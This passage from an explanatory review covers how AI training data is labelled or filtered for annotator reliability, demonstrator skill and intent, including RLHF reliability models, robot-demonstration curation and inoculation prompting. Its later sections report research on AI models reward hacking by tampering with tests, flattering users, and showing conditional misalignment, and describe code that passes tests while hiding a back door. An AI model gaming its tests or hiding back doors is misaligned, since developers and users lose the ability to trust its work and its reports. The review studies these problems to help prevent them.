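They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. An annotator who skims may also pick the shorter answer, so a disagreement over length could reflect inattention as well as taste.

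Standard reward models hide these disagreements. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when annotators agreed on which was better. The predicted gap was still 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on such rewards learns to favor one group's preferred answer almost as strongly as if all the annotators had agreed.

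Experts don't necessarily agree more than crowd workers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities. The psychiatrists had practised for 90 minutes with a shared scoring guide. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about answers on ADHD.

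The lowest figure was for how well an answer made clear a chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. In an interview, C explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither A's standard nor C's.

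Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three legitimate schools of practice, one putting safety first, another engagement and the third cultural context. The evidence that C applied a deliberate standard is strong, but the evidence for schools is weaker because each had only one member, and the psychiatrists were interviewed after they had done the ratings, so they may have been rationalising their habits. The researchers also cite C's high scores for potential harm as a sign of a consistent outlook, but their paper gives opposite accounts of which end of that scale means harm.

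### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and made one up on the spot in 14. For instance, an annotator gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view.

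Neither "values" nor "mistakes" describes most of these labels well, because an annotator who has no preference can't express one, correctly or incorrectly. Training still fits the reward model to these labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They report that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure calls for some caution because the paper doesn't explain how it follows from these counts, and it may combine them.

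The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Filtering for consistency would therefore change the panel's values as well as its reliability, by making it stricter.

The filter's measure of reliability is also doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen ratings from the same person. Suppose someone gives a request for a helpline number a rating of 5 and a request for self-harm methods a rating of 95. Because both requests share a theme, this careful annotator looks inconsistent, while one who rates everything about self-harm 90 looks reliable. Such blanket ratings might also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Asking people the same question twice avoids this problem, but PluriHarms contains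 no repeated questions.

### Estimating rewards and reliability together

If annotators differ in reliability, a developer can try to estimate each person's reliability from the labels themselves. The usual model gives annotator k a personal coefficient β_k in the Boltzmann rule:

P(k picks a over b) = σ(β_k(R(a) − R(b)))

Everyone shares the reward R. As before, a negative β_k describes someone who tends to pick the answer with the lower reward.

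Suppose three annotators each judge 100 pairs, each pair containing a working security check and a broken one. Annotators 1 and 2 each pick the working check in 88 pairs, and annotator 3 picks it in 12.

| Annotator | Picks the working check | β if R(a) − R(b) = 2 | β if R(a) − R(b) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12% | −1 | 1 |

Both readings fit the labels equally well, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves each product unchanged, as it did for a single demonstrator. Comparing several annotators' labels does reveal that annotator 3 is opposed to the other two, but not which side is right.

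*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called BoRaEM to estimate the rewards and the coefficients jointly. For each comparison i, dᵢ is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

1. Start with a guess for every reward and every β.
2. For each comparison, calculate ηᵢ = β_k dᵢ and a weight κᵢ = tanh(ηᵢ/2)/(2ηᵢ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The weight is close to 1/4 when the current guess barely favours either answer, and smaller when it strongly favours one.
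3. Update each annotator's coefficient to β_k = Σdᵢ / (2Σκᵢdᵢ²), adding up over that annotator's comparisons.
4. Keep the coefficients fixed and find the best rewards by solving a set of linear equations. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they settle.
5. Rescale the rewards and coefficients, then return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The sum Σdᵢ in step 3 determines the sign of β_k. β_k is positive if the annotator mostly picks the answer with the higher estimated reward, and negative if they mostly pick the one with the lower. In step 4, a pick by an annotator with a negative β_k counts in favour of the answer they rejected.

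Suppose the calculation in the example starts with β = 1 for everyone. The annotators picked the working check 188 times out of 300, so the first estimate of the reward gap is ln(188/112) ≈ 0.52. Step 3 then gives annotators 1 and 2 a β of about 3 and annotator 3 a β of about −3. After more rounds and rescaling, the coefficients are 1, 1 and −1 and the gap is about 2. Annotator 3's labels now support the working check, so the estimate uses all 300 labels instead of the 200 that would remain if the developer had removed annotator 3.

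If annotator 2 had been reversed as well, the working check would have had only 112 picks. The first gap would have been −0.52, and the same steps would have ended with a reward that favors the broken check and a β of −1 for the one reliable annotator.

On real data, BoRaEM has made little difference so far. Shejole and colleagues tested it on about 250,000 judgements of which of two photographed people was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model that treated all workers alike. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%, and an older method for estimating reliability did slightly better than BoRaEM. The photo dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy questions, which left less for BoRaEM to correct. Its advantage was large when the researchers added simulated workers who answered at random,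 always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. Age has a correct answer, so these tests show how the method handles mistakes but not values.

### Trust, ignore or invert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the same formula to train simulated robots. Their method, TriTrust, learns a reward from experts who compare pairs of recorded movements. The reward is a neural network, so it also applies to movements that nobody has judged. The coefficient β_k becomes a trust value, which changes at each training step in proportion to

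Σ (y − σ(β_k ΔR)) × ΔR

Here ΔR is the current reward of the first movement minus that of the second, and y is 1 if the expert picked the first and 0 if they picked the second. The bracket measures how far the expert's pick was from the prediction.

- **Trust:** if an expert's picks usually agree with the current reward, trust rises and their labels have more influence.
- **Ignore:** if the picks have no relation to the reward, trust drifts towards zero.
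- **Invert:** if the picks usually oppose the reward, trust becomes negative and the method reverses their labels.

The trust values and the reward thus depend on each other. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for every movement. The first change to the reward is roughly a majority vote, and later steps reinforce the result. They also tried starting from a large random reward, which gives the process an arbitrary direction before it has used any labels. The table shows how often 200 simulated runs ended with the correct sign.

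| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, starting at zero led to the correct sign about 99% of the time whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two were equal. Experts who answered at random mattered much less. The method therefore requires more reliable experts than reversed ones, even if most experts are neither. Experts who reversed a random subset of their answers ended up with trust near zero or slightly above, so the method mostly ignored them.

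Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the labels determine the reward up to an added constant and a single choice of sign for everybody, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the movements and the experts judged enough of the same pairs. Without that overlap, for example if one annotator judged only code and another only poems, each person's sign could be reversed separately. In the TriTrust experiments, every expert judged different pairs, and the method relied on the shared neural network to connect them. This worked in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

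No amount of labelling can show that the majority condition holds. It can fail even when no annotator is malicious, because novices often share a misconception. If nine annotators prefer the tidier-looking check and one security specialist notices the missing line, the specialist gets the negative coefficient. TriTrust would then invert the specialist's labels, the only informed ones, and count them in favour of the broken code.

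### When the minority isn't wrong

The objection to all these methods is that a shared reward can't represent people who want something different. Suppose the three annotators are now choosing between a short answer, a, and a detailed one, b, and their picks are the same as before. Annotators 1 and 2 like short answers, and annotator 3 likes detail. The calculation doesn't change, so annotator 3 again has a β of −1, and each of their picks for a detailed answer is treated as evidence that the short one is better. This misrepresents what annotator 3 wants, which leaving out their labels would not do.

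Most minorities disagree with the majority only on some questions, which makes the damage harder to see. An annotator might judge 80 factual comparisons as well as anyone, agreeing with the shared reward 88% of the time, but hold the opposite view on 20 moral ones and agree only 12% of the time. Their overall agreement is then 73%, and if the reward gap is always 2, the best-fitting β is about 0.49. This annotator looks half as reliable as the others, so their moral views reduce the influence of their factual labels.

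Psychiatrist C would fail any answer that doesn't mention that the user is talking to an AI. If neither of two answers mentions it, C has no reason to prefer either by that standard and, if forced to choose, might pick almost at random. C could then end up with a β near zero, and a strict standard that nearly every answer fails would look the same as carelessness.

Recent work on language models still makes the assumption behind these errors. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference, and score annotators by how often they report it. They say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer, but an annotator with unusual values will still have a low score. Their method gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree, but under their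 formula even an evenly split comparison keeps at least half of the maximum weight. The language model still trains towards whichever answer the method infers is the true preference.

These methods are safest for questions of fact, where annotators share a single target and a reversed annotator is wrong. They can also work for extension, if the designers label enough examples themselves to fix the sign. For community views or authority, a negative coefficient is a reason to find out more about the annotator before changing their labels.

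### Separate rewards

One reply to the objection is to drop the shared reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe models in which reliability varies with the type of question or the annotator's background, and others in which the reward itself is personal. One personal model has the form

R_k(x, y) = v_kᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer, φ lists the answer's features, and v_k describes annotator k. The matrix Θ, which the model learns from everyone's labels, determines how much each kind of person values each feature. The model can now represent a taste for detail as a preference, so it no longer has to give annotator 3 a negative β.

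If each annotator has a personal reward, any mistake can be explained as a preference. In the security example, a reward that favours code with a missing line would fit annotator 3's picks perfectly, so none of them would count as mistakes. A shared reward tends to create the opposite problem, because it treats unusual values as errors. Giving each group its own reward is a compromise that treats one person's odd picks as noise and a pattern across the whole group as a preference. But a group can share a misconception as easily as a value, and somebody has to decide which groups to recognise.

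Separate rewards also leave open whose reward the model should follow. Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal one or some robust combination. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes two existing answers, both of which involve a moral choice that the labels can't settle. Jury learning, from 2022, predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. A 2024 method gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model currently fits worst.

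Zhang and colleagues use a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. It distinguished disputed comparisons from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find disputes to investigate, but couldn't tell from the spread of scores whether a dispute comes from values or mistakes.

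### Questions with known answers

As with a single demonstrator, tasks where the right choice is known can determine the sign. A developer can include comparisons where the better answer is certain, such as between a program that passes its tests and one that crashes, and check how each annotator labels them. Knowing one annotator's reliability can also determine the signs for everyone who labeled some of the same comparisons.

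Questions with known answers help with the minority objection because they measure competence where values hardly matter. If annotator 3 does well on them but still prefers detailed answers, the developer has good reason to treat the preference as real. Asking some questions twice also helps check whether an annotator has a settled preference at all.

| Questions with known answers | Same question asked again | Disputed questions | Most likely explanation |
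|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Same answer | Against the majority | Different values |
| Mostly right | Answer changes | No clear pattern | No settled preference |
| About half right | Answer changes | No clear pattern | Inattention or guessing |
| Mostly wrong | Same answer | Against the majority | A misread scale, a shared misconception or sabotage |

Shejole and colleagues object that known-answer questions are costly and often unavailable. The questions also have to resemble the real task. A worker who can tell a child from a pensioner in a photograph may still be poor at judging a five-year difference, and a programmer who notices a crash may not know that a bank message can be replayed. For moral questions, the developer would have to supply the "known" answers, so the test would measure agreement with the developer. That is appropriate if annotators are meant to extend the developer's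 judgment, but not if they are meant to be authorities themselves.

Neither check detects when people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answers every time, even if others take it to mean comforting. This person could get every factual question right and still appear to have unusual values. The interviews with the psychiatrists revealed such a difference over what counts as making a chatbot's limits clear, which the ratings alone would not have explained. A saboteur could also answer the obvious test questions correctly and mislabel only the comparisons that matter to them.

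## How can data be labelled or filtered for competence?

Questions with known answers measure how well an annotator does a task the developer chose, and ratings, success rates and test results do the same for demonstrators. A person usually needs both the ability and the wish to do the task to score highly, so a low score may mean that either was missing. A chess player who loses on purpose gets the same rating as a weaker player who is trying to win. A high score is therefore some evidence that the person intended to do well, but only on what the score measures.

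### Expertise estimated from the demonstrations

Developers often know who produced each demonstration but not how good that person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which learns one shared policy π\* together with each demonstrator's expertise in each state. Expertise is a number between 0 and 1:

ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

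Here f(s) lists how much each of several skills matters in state s, and ωᵢ lists how good demonstrator i is at each of them. The dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. Nobody names the skills in advance, because the method learns both lists from the data. If the demonstrator chooses from a fixed set of |A| actions, ILEED assumes that they behave as follows:

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

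A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the shared policy, and one with an expertise of 0 acts at random. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. If every expertise value were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning.

The split between policy and expertise isn't always unique. Suppose everyone picks the better of two actions 73% of the time. This could mean that the shared policy picks it 73% of the time and everyone follows the policy perfectly, or that the policy always picks it and everyone has an expertise of 0.46. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the right policy under certain conditions, including that f is already known.

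ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In one test, each of three demonstrators was perfect at one of three grid tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, while ILEED earned 0.70 by learning whom to follow in each task. This was the only experiment in which ILEED let expertise vary between states, because a single number per person worked just as well elsewhere. On chess endings with only kings and pawns, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the correct order of strength without seeing their ratings, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

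### A skilled operator with an unusual goal

ILEED measures skill by agreement with a shared policy, so it cannot represent someone who is good at doing something else. There is a real case of this in robomimic, a dataset released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). One experienced operator used a robot arm to record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the arm puts a drink can in the correct bin. In the other, it picks up the can and throws it out of the robot's reach. The operator was equally skilled both times, and only the goal differed. The dataset's documentation nevertheless labels the throws "bad" and describes the pairs as a test of learning from "mixed quality human data".

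To see how ILEED would assess such a person, suppose that eleven operators each release a can 100 times, with ten possible places for it to land.

| Operator | In the bin | Thrown away | In each of eight other places | Estimated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine operators who want it in the bin (each) | 91 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A beginner who wants it in the bin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A skilled operator who wants it thrown away | 1 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

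The best-fitting shared policy always puts the can in the bin. For each of the nine, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91, which matches their record. The last operator hits the bin less often than someone acting at random would, so the closest fit is the lowest possible expertise. Judged by their own goal, the last operator would score 0.9 like the others.

A developer who wants cans in the bin may be content with this result, since ILEED disregards the throws. But with a single expertise value per person, it would also disregard the same operator's skilful way of picking up cans. The estimate also depends on who else is in the group. If nine operators threw the can away and one used the bin, the one who used the bin would get the zero, despite doing what the developer wanted. If two used the bin and one threw the can away, the best fit would rate all three as skilled, with a shared policy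 that throws away about a third of the cans.

When an annotator's coefficient is negative, the method reverses that person's labels. ILEED's expertise values cannot be negative, so ILEED can ignore an operator's demonstrations but not reverse them. Its successor, IRLEED, includes a term for each operator's own version of the goal, but penalises large departures from the shared goal.

In the records, the beginner's cans land anywhere, while the skilled operator's nearly always go to the same place. This consistency, like an unbroken run of wrong answers, suggests a purpose, but it could also come from a misunderstanding.

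### Scoring each demonstration by its effect

Recent work in robotics tends to score individual demonstrations instead of demonstrators. According to *TUCO* (2026), some of these methods measure properties of the demonstration itself, such as how smoothly the arm moves. Others estimate how useful the demonstration is for a particular task or policy, or try to keep the dataset varied.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate usefulness from a robot's own successes and failures:

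1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it 25 to 100 times.
2. For each action the robot took, use the network's gradients to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely.
3. Add these influences up for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones.
4. Keep the demonstrations with the highest totals and train again.

CUPID doesn't always favour the demonstrations that look best. In simulated tasks, one of the rival methods selected more of the demonstrations that people had rated highly, but policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. In another experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The operator slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the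 bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84–88% of trials. Two methods that also scored quality had given the pick-up demonstrations lower scores because those demonstrations varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin.

Here the less common method was more useful than the usual one. But both methods served the same goal, and CUPID credits demonstrations only for what the developer counts as success. If the developer counted a thrown can as a success, CUPID would favour demonstrations of throwing.

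The same is true when a developer defines the task by example. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score each demonstrated action by how closely its effect on the network resembles that of the most similar action in a small validation set, then average the scores over the whole demonstration. They tested whether this could filter the throws out of the paired can recordings, using ten successful placements as the validation set. They removed the reaching movements from those ten, because the operator reached for the can in the same way whether or not they meant to throw it. A validation set of ten throws would presumably have filtered out the placements instead. The method can select for intent, but whoever chose the ten examples determines which intent. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) also relies on target demonstrations. It compares a pretrained policy's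 errors on them with its errors on each candidate, so it needs far fewer resources than methods that test the robot.

It is less clear how much such filtering improves performance. *CuraEval* (2026) compared several methods on mixed-skill data and found that training on a curated subset did not significantly beat training on all the data in any of its three main settings. On a task where the robot fits a square nut over a rod, CUPID reached 82.0% with three-quarters of the data and 79.7% with all of it, a difference within the margin of error. But *RoboDrop* (2026) reports a rise from 35% to 64% on four real-robot tasks after removing demonstrations that pulled the network in a different direction from clean ones. The demonstrations in *CuraEval* were all successful, if sometimes clumsy, so removing some of them may have helped less.

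### Discarding weak data or labelling it

If a developer already knows how skilled the demonstrators are, the simplest filter is to keep only the best demonstrators' data. This can be tested with Robomimic, for which Mandlekar and colleagues recruited two experienced operators ("better"), two adequate ones ("okay") and two beginners ("worse"), and recorded 50 successful demonstrations from each operator for several tasks. The table shows success rates on the square-nut task for plain behaviour cloning, for a version that remembers recent steps, and for ILEED.

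| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better operators only (100 demonstrations) | 58.7% | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Better and worse (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Better and okay (200) | 56.7% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six operators (300) | 52.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator (200) | 78.7% | 84.0% | not tested |

Adding the beginners' demonstrations made plain cloning worse but helped the version with memory, so the same data can help or harm depending on the learner. Good data was still better than mixed data of the same size, since 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator beat every mixture. Estimating expertise helped most when data was scarce and made no difference with data from all six operators.

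Another option is to keep the weak data and tell the model which data is weak. Maia-2 does this for chess by attaching the players' ratings to every position. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) does it for a general-purpose robot model. Each training recording comes with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag for any segment that contains a mistake. When the robot is running, the developers ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a short duration.

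The researchers tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Performance kept improving as they added worse demonstrations with labels, but could fall when they added them without labels. This is good evidence for labelling worse demonstrations rather than discarding them, at least for a large model and when people are willing to do the scoring.

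The mistake flag doesn't separate competence from intent, though. Ai and colleagues apply it both when the robot fails to grasp an object, which is a failure of execution, and when it performs the wrong subtask, which may be a good demonstration of a different subtask.

*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looks for recordings whose written instruction doesn't match what the robot does, such as when the instruction mentions a bottle but the robot picks up a mug. A real robot trained on all the data succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the mismatched recordings raised this to 78.8%, while correcting their instructions instead raised it to 90.0%. Removal also discarded examples of competent movement, which a robot needs for any task, whereas correcting the stated goal turned these apparently bad demonstrations into good ones. The corrected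 instructions describe what the robot did, but not the operator's reasons.

### Programs that pass their tests

Developers can often filter code by keeping whatever passes its tests, without judging how skilled each programmer is. For example, a developer might collect programs that check a bank's messages and test each program with three messages, numbered 1, 2 and 1. A program passes if it accepts the first two and refuses the third.

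| Programmer | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and skilled | Records each number and refuses repeats | Passes |
| Honest but forgetful | Looks for repeats in a list that it never fills | Fails |
| Wants to fool the tests | Refuses the third message it receives, whatever the number | Passes |
| Wants a way in | Refuses repeats, except of one secret number | Passes |

The filter keeps both dishonest programs and removes only the well-meaning beginner's. More tests would soon catch the program that always refuses the third message, if the developer sends different numbers in a different order. They would probably miss the back door, because with about 4.3 billion possible numbers, a million random tests for repeats would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of trying the secret one.

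Filtering can even raise the share of deceptive code. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs are honest attempts, and 60% of them pass the tests. The other 100 are deceptive, and 95% of them pass because their programmers wrote them with the tests in mind. The filter keeps 540 honest programs and 95 deceptive ones, so the deceptive share rises from 10% to 15%. Passing a test is evidence of good intent only if well-meaning people pass it more often than others do, and a skilled saboteur will make sure to pass at least as often.

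An outcome filter can separate aims if they lead to different results on the test. It would remove every demonstration in the robomimic pairs where the can is thrown, because the can doesn't end up in the bin. But it would keep all 300 demonstrations by the six operators of mixed ability, since even the beginners eventually succeeded. The filter may select for skill, intent, both or neither, depending on what the test can detect.

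### Quality tags in language-model training

Language-model developers can also label text by quality instead of removing it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate short segments of text, and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one. The model then learned to predict text given its tag:

loss = average of −log π(text | tag)

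After training, the developer supplies the "good" tag. The model has also learned from the bad text, but is less likely to imitate it. This cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten in small models, and balanced reducing unwanted text against keeping general ability better than filtering did.

A tag reflects only what its scorer measures. Korbak and colleagues used separate scorers for offensive language, for personal information and for whether Python code followed a standard style guide. The style scorer comes closest to measuring competence, but it would give neatly formatted code with a back door the same "good" tag as neatly formatted code without one. Offensive language has more to do with intent, but a fraudulent message written politely would also get a good score.

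Some tags name a source instead of giving a score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each document's web address before its text for most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 50% more data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt also made harmful output less likely. An address indicates its writers' purpose as well as their expertise, so it doesn't solve the earlier problem of experts who write about their own company's products.

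### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A tag would be more useful if models learned to give more weight to reliable sources without being told to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They fine-tuned models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. When the researchers then trained the models on new definitions, the models relied more on those with the first tag.

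This seems to conflict with the finding mentioned earlier that a source's credibility had little effect on which claims fine-tuned models adopted. *Story Imprinting* attributes that finding to Slocum and colleagues (2025) and notes that they trained each model on documents about a single claim.

That may explain the conflict. The models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained saw both reliable and unreliable sources, and using the tag helped them predict the answers. When all the documents support one claim, a model can lower its loss by learning the claim, regardless of who makes it. If this is right, the training data has to name a trustworthy source and also show that its statements are more reliable than other people's. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

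A model that learns to trust reliable sources may not learn why the others are unreliable. In the experiment with made-up names, the unreliable tag marked definitions that disagreed with the rest of the data. Either an ignorant author or a liar could have written them, and the best response to the tag would be the same in both cases. A liar who is usually accurate would cause more trouble, because their statements would be tagged reliable until they had a reason to deceive.

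## How can data be labelled or filtered for intent?

A developer can change the request that an answer responds to instead of tagging the answer's source, as in the educational version of the insecure-code data. Inoculation prompting extends this idea to other datasets. The developer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour and leaves the answers unchanged, so that they no longer imply a bad character.

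### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, concentrated on emergent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied data that teaches a useful skill along with a fault such as cheating or flattery. The procedure is short:

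1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training answers, such as code that cheats on its tests.
2. Write several instructions that request it, try each on the untrained model, and keep the one that produces the most of it.
3. Add that instruction to the training prompts without changing the answers.
4. Fine-tune as usual.
5. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

The training loss suggests why this works. Suppose a model would write a security hole 2% of the time on an ordinary request and 80% of the time when told to be malicious. An example with a hole then adds −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the loss without the instruction, but only −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.2 with it, so training has much less to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the strength of an inoculation prompt by this difference:

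A = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the model before training, x is the request and y is the answer. In the example, A is ln 40 ≈ 3.7. Under the persona selection model, the instruction explains the answer, so the answer is weaker evidence of malice.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in all-capitals Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of answers were in all-capitals English when the test prompt asked for concise replies, but 35% were when it didn't. The method can separate two habits that appear together in every example, but how well it does so depends on the test prompt.

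They then used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three. "You are evil" worked much less well than "You are malicious". An instruction that discussed writing code without mentioning errors had no effect, so just changing the prompt isn't enough.

The inoculated models still wrote insecure code on coding tasks. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted the model to learn the narrow task without the broad malice. But a developer whose data contains honest mistakes would want the model to write secure code. An instruction about malice changes what the mistakes imply about the author, but it doesn't correct the mistakes.

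Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that pass a visible test by hard-coding its answer and fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original model did. The researchers suggest that it learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from these programs without learning to cheat.

Their other experiments involved flattery in maths tutoring, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and rude but persuasive replies on Reddit. Most of the prompts against flattery reduced it with a small loss of maths accuracy, and four of the five against rudeness worked. In four of the five cases they tested, prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training tended to inoculate better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the model didn't cheat when asked, so they couldn't choose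 a prompt this way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with harmful advice, where inoculation prompts often failed to produce the behaviour before training, possibly because the model refused. The method also requires the developer to know which behaviour to ask for.

### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. This is called reward hacking. Training on successful cheats can make the model broadly misaligned, as rewarding wrong answers did for o3-mini. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation cut this misalignment by 75–90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since begun using inoculation to train Claude.

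MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same instruction when the model generated its attempts and when it trained on them, then tested the model without the instruction. They also rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned on the result, which is closer to relabelling an existing dataset. This didn't prevent misalignment, particularly on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

### When the behaviour comes back

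Inoculation can leave a model with conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational coding data to check for this. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions included classroom wording like that in the training data, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the wording alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

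A stated good purpose therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of bad examples. Tan and colleagues had already seen a weaker sign of this in 2025. The original educational result is still evidence that models respond to implied motives, but part of the effect was to tie the misalignment to a context missing from the first tests.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Some harmless system prompts, including ones that asked for truthfulness, later brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts did not do this in the original model or in models trained on secure code. In another experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt could revive the behaviour, so developers can't solve the problem by blocking that prompt's exact wording.

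Their explanation is that a model can lower its loss by changing its behaviour either in general or only in certain contexts. Inoculation reduces the general change but can leave the contextual one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this with measurements inside Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour put the model into internal states closer to those of the inoculated training context, and this closeness predicted the return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours, but it fits the account in *Story Imprinting* that behaviour carries over between similar internal states.

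Because MacDiarmid and colleagues had good results, Dubiński and colleagues looked for differences between the two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers (on-policy training) and often writes out its reasoning first. They tested each feature separately by fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers.

| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers when the test prompt repeats the label |
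|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, answering directly | 18.4% |
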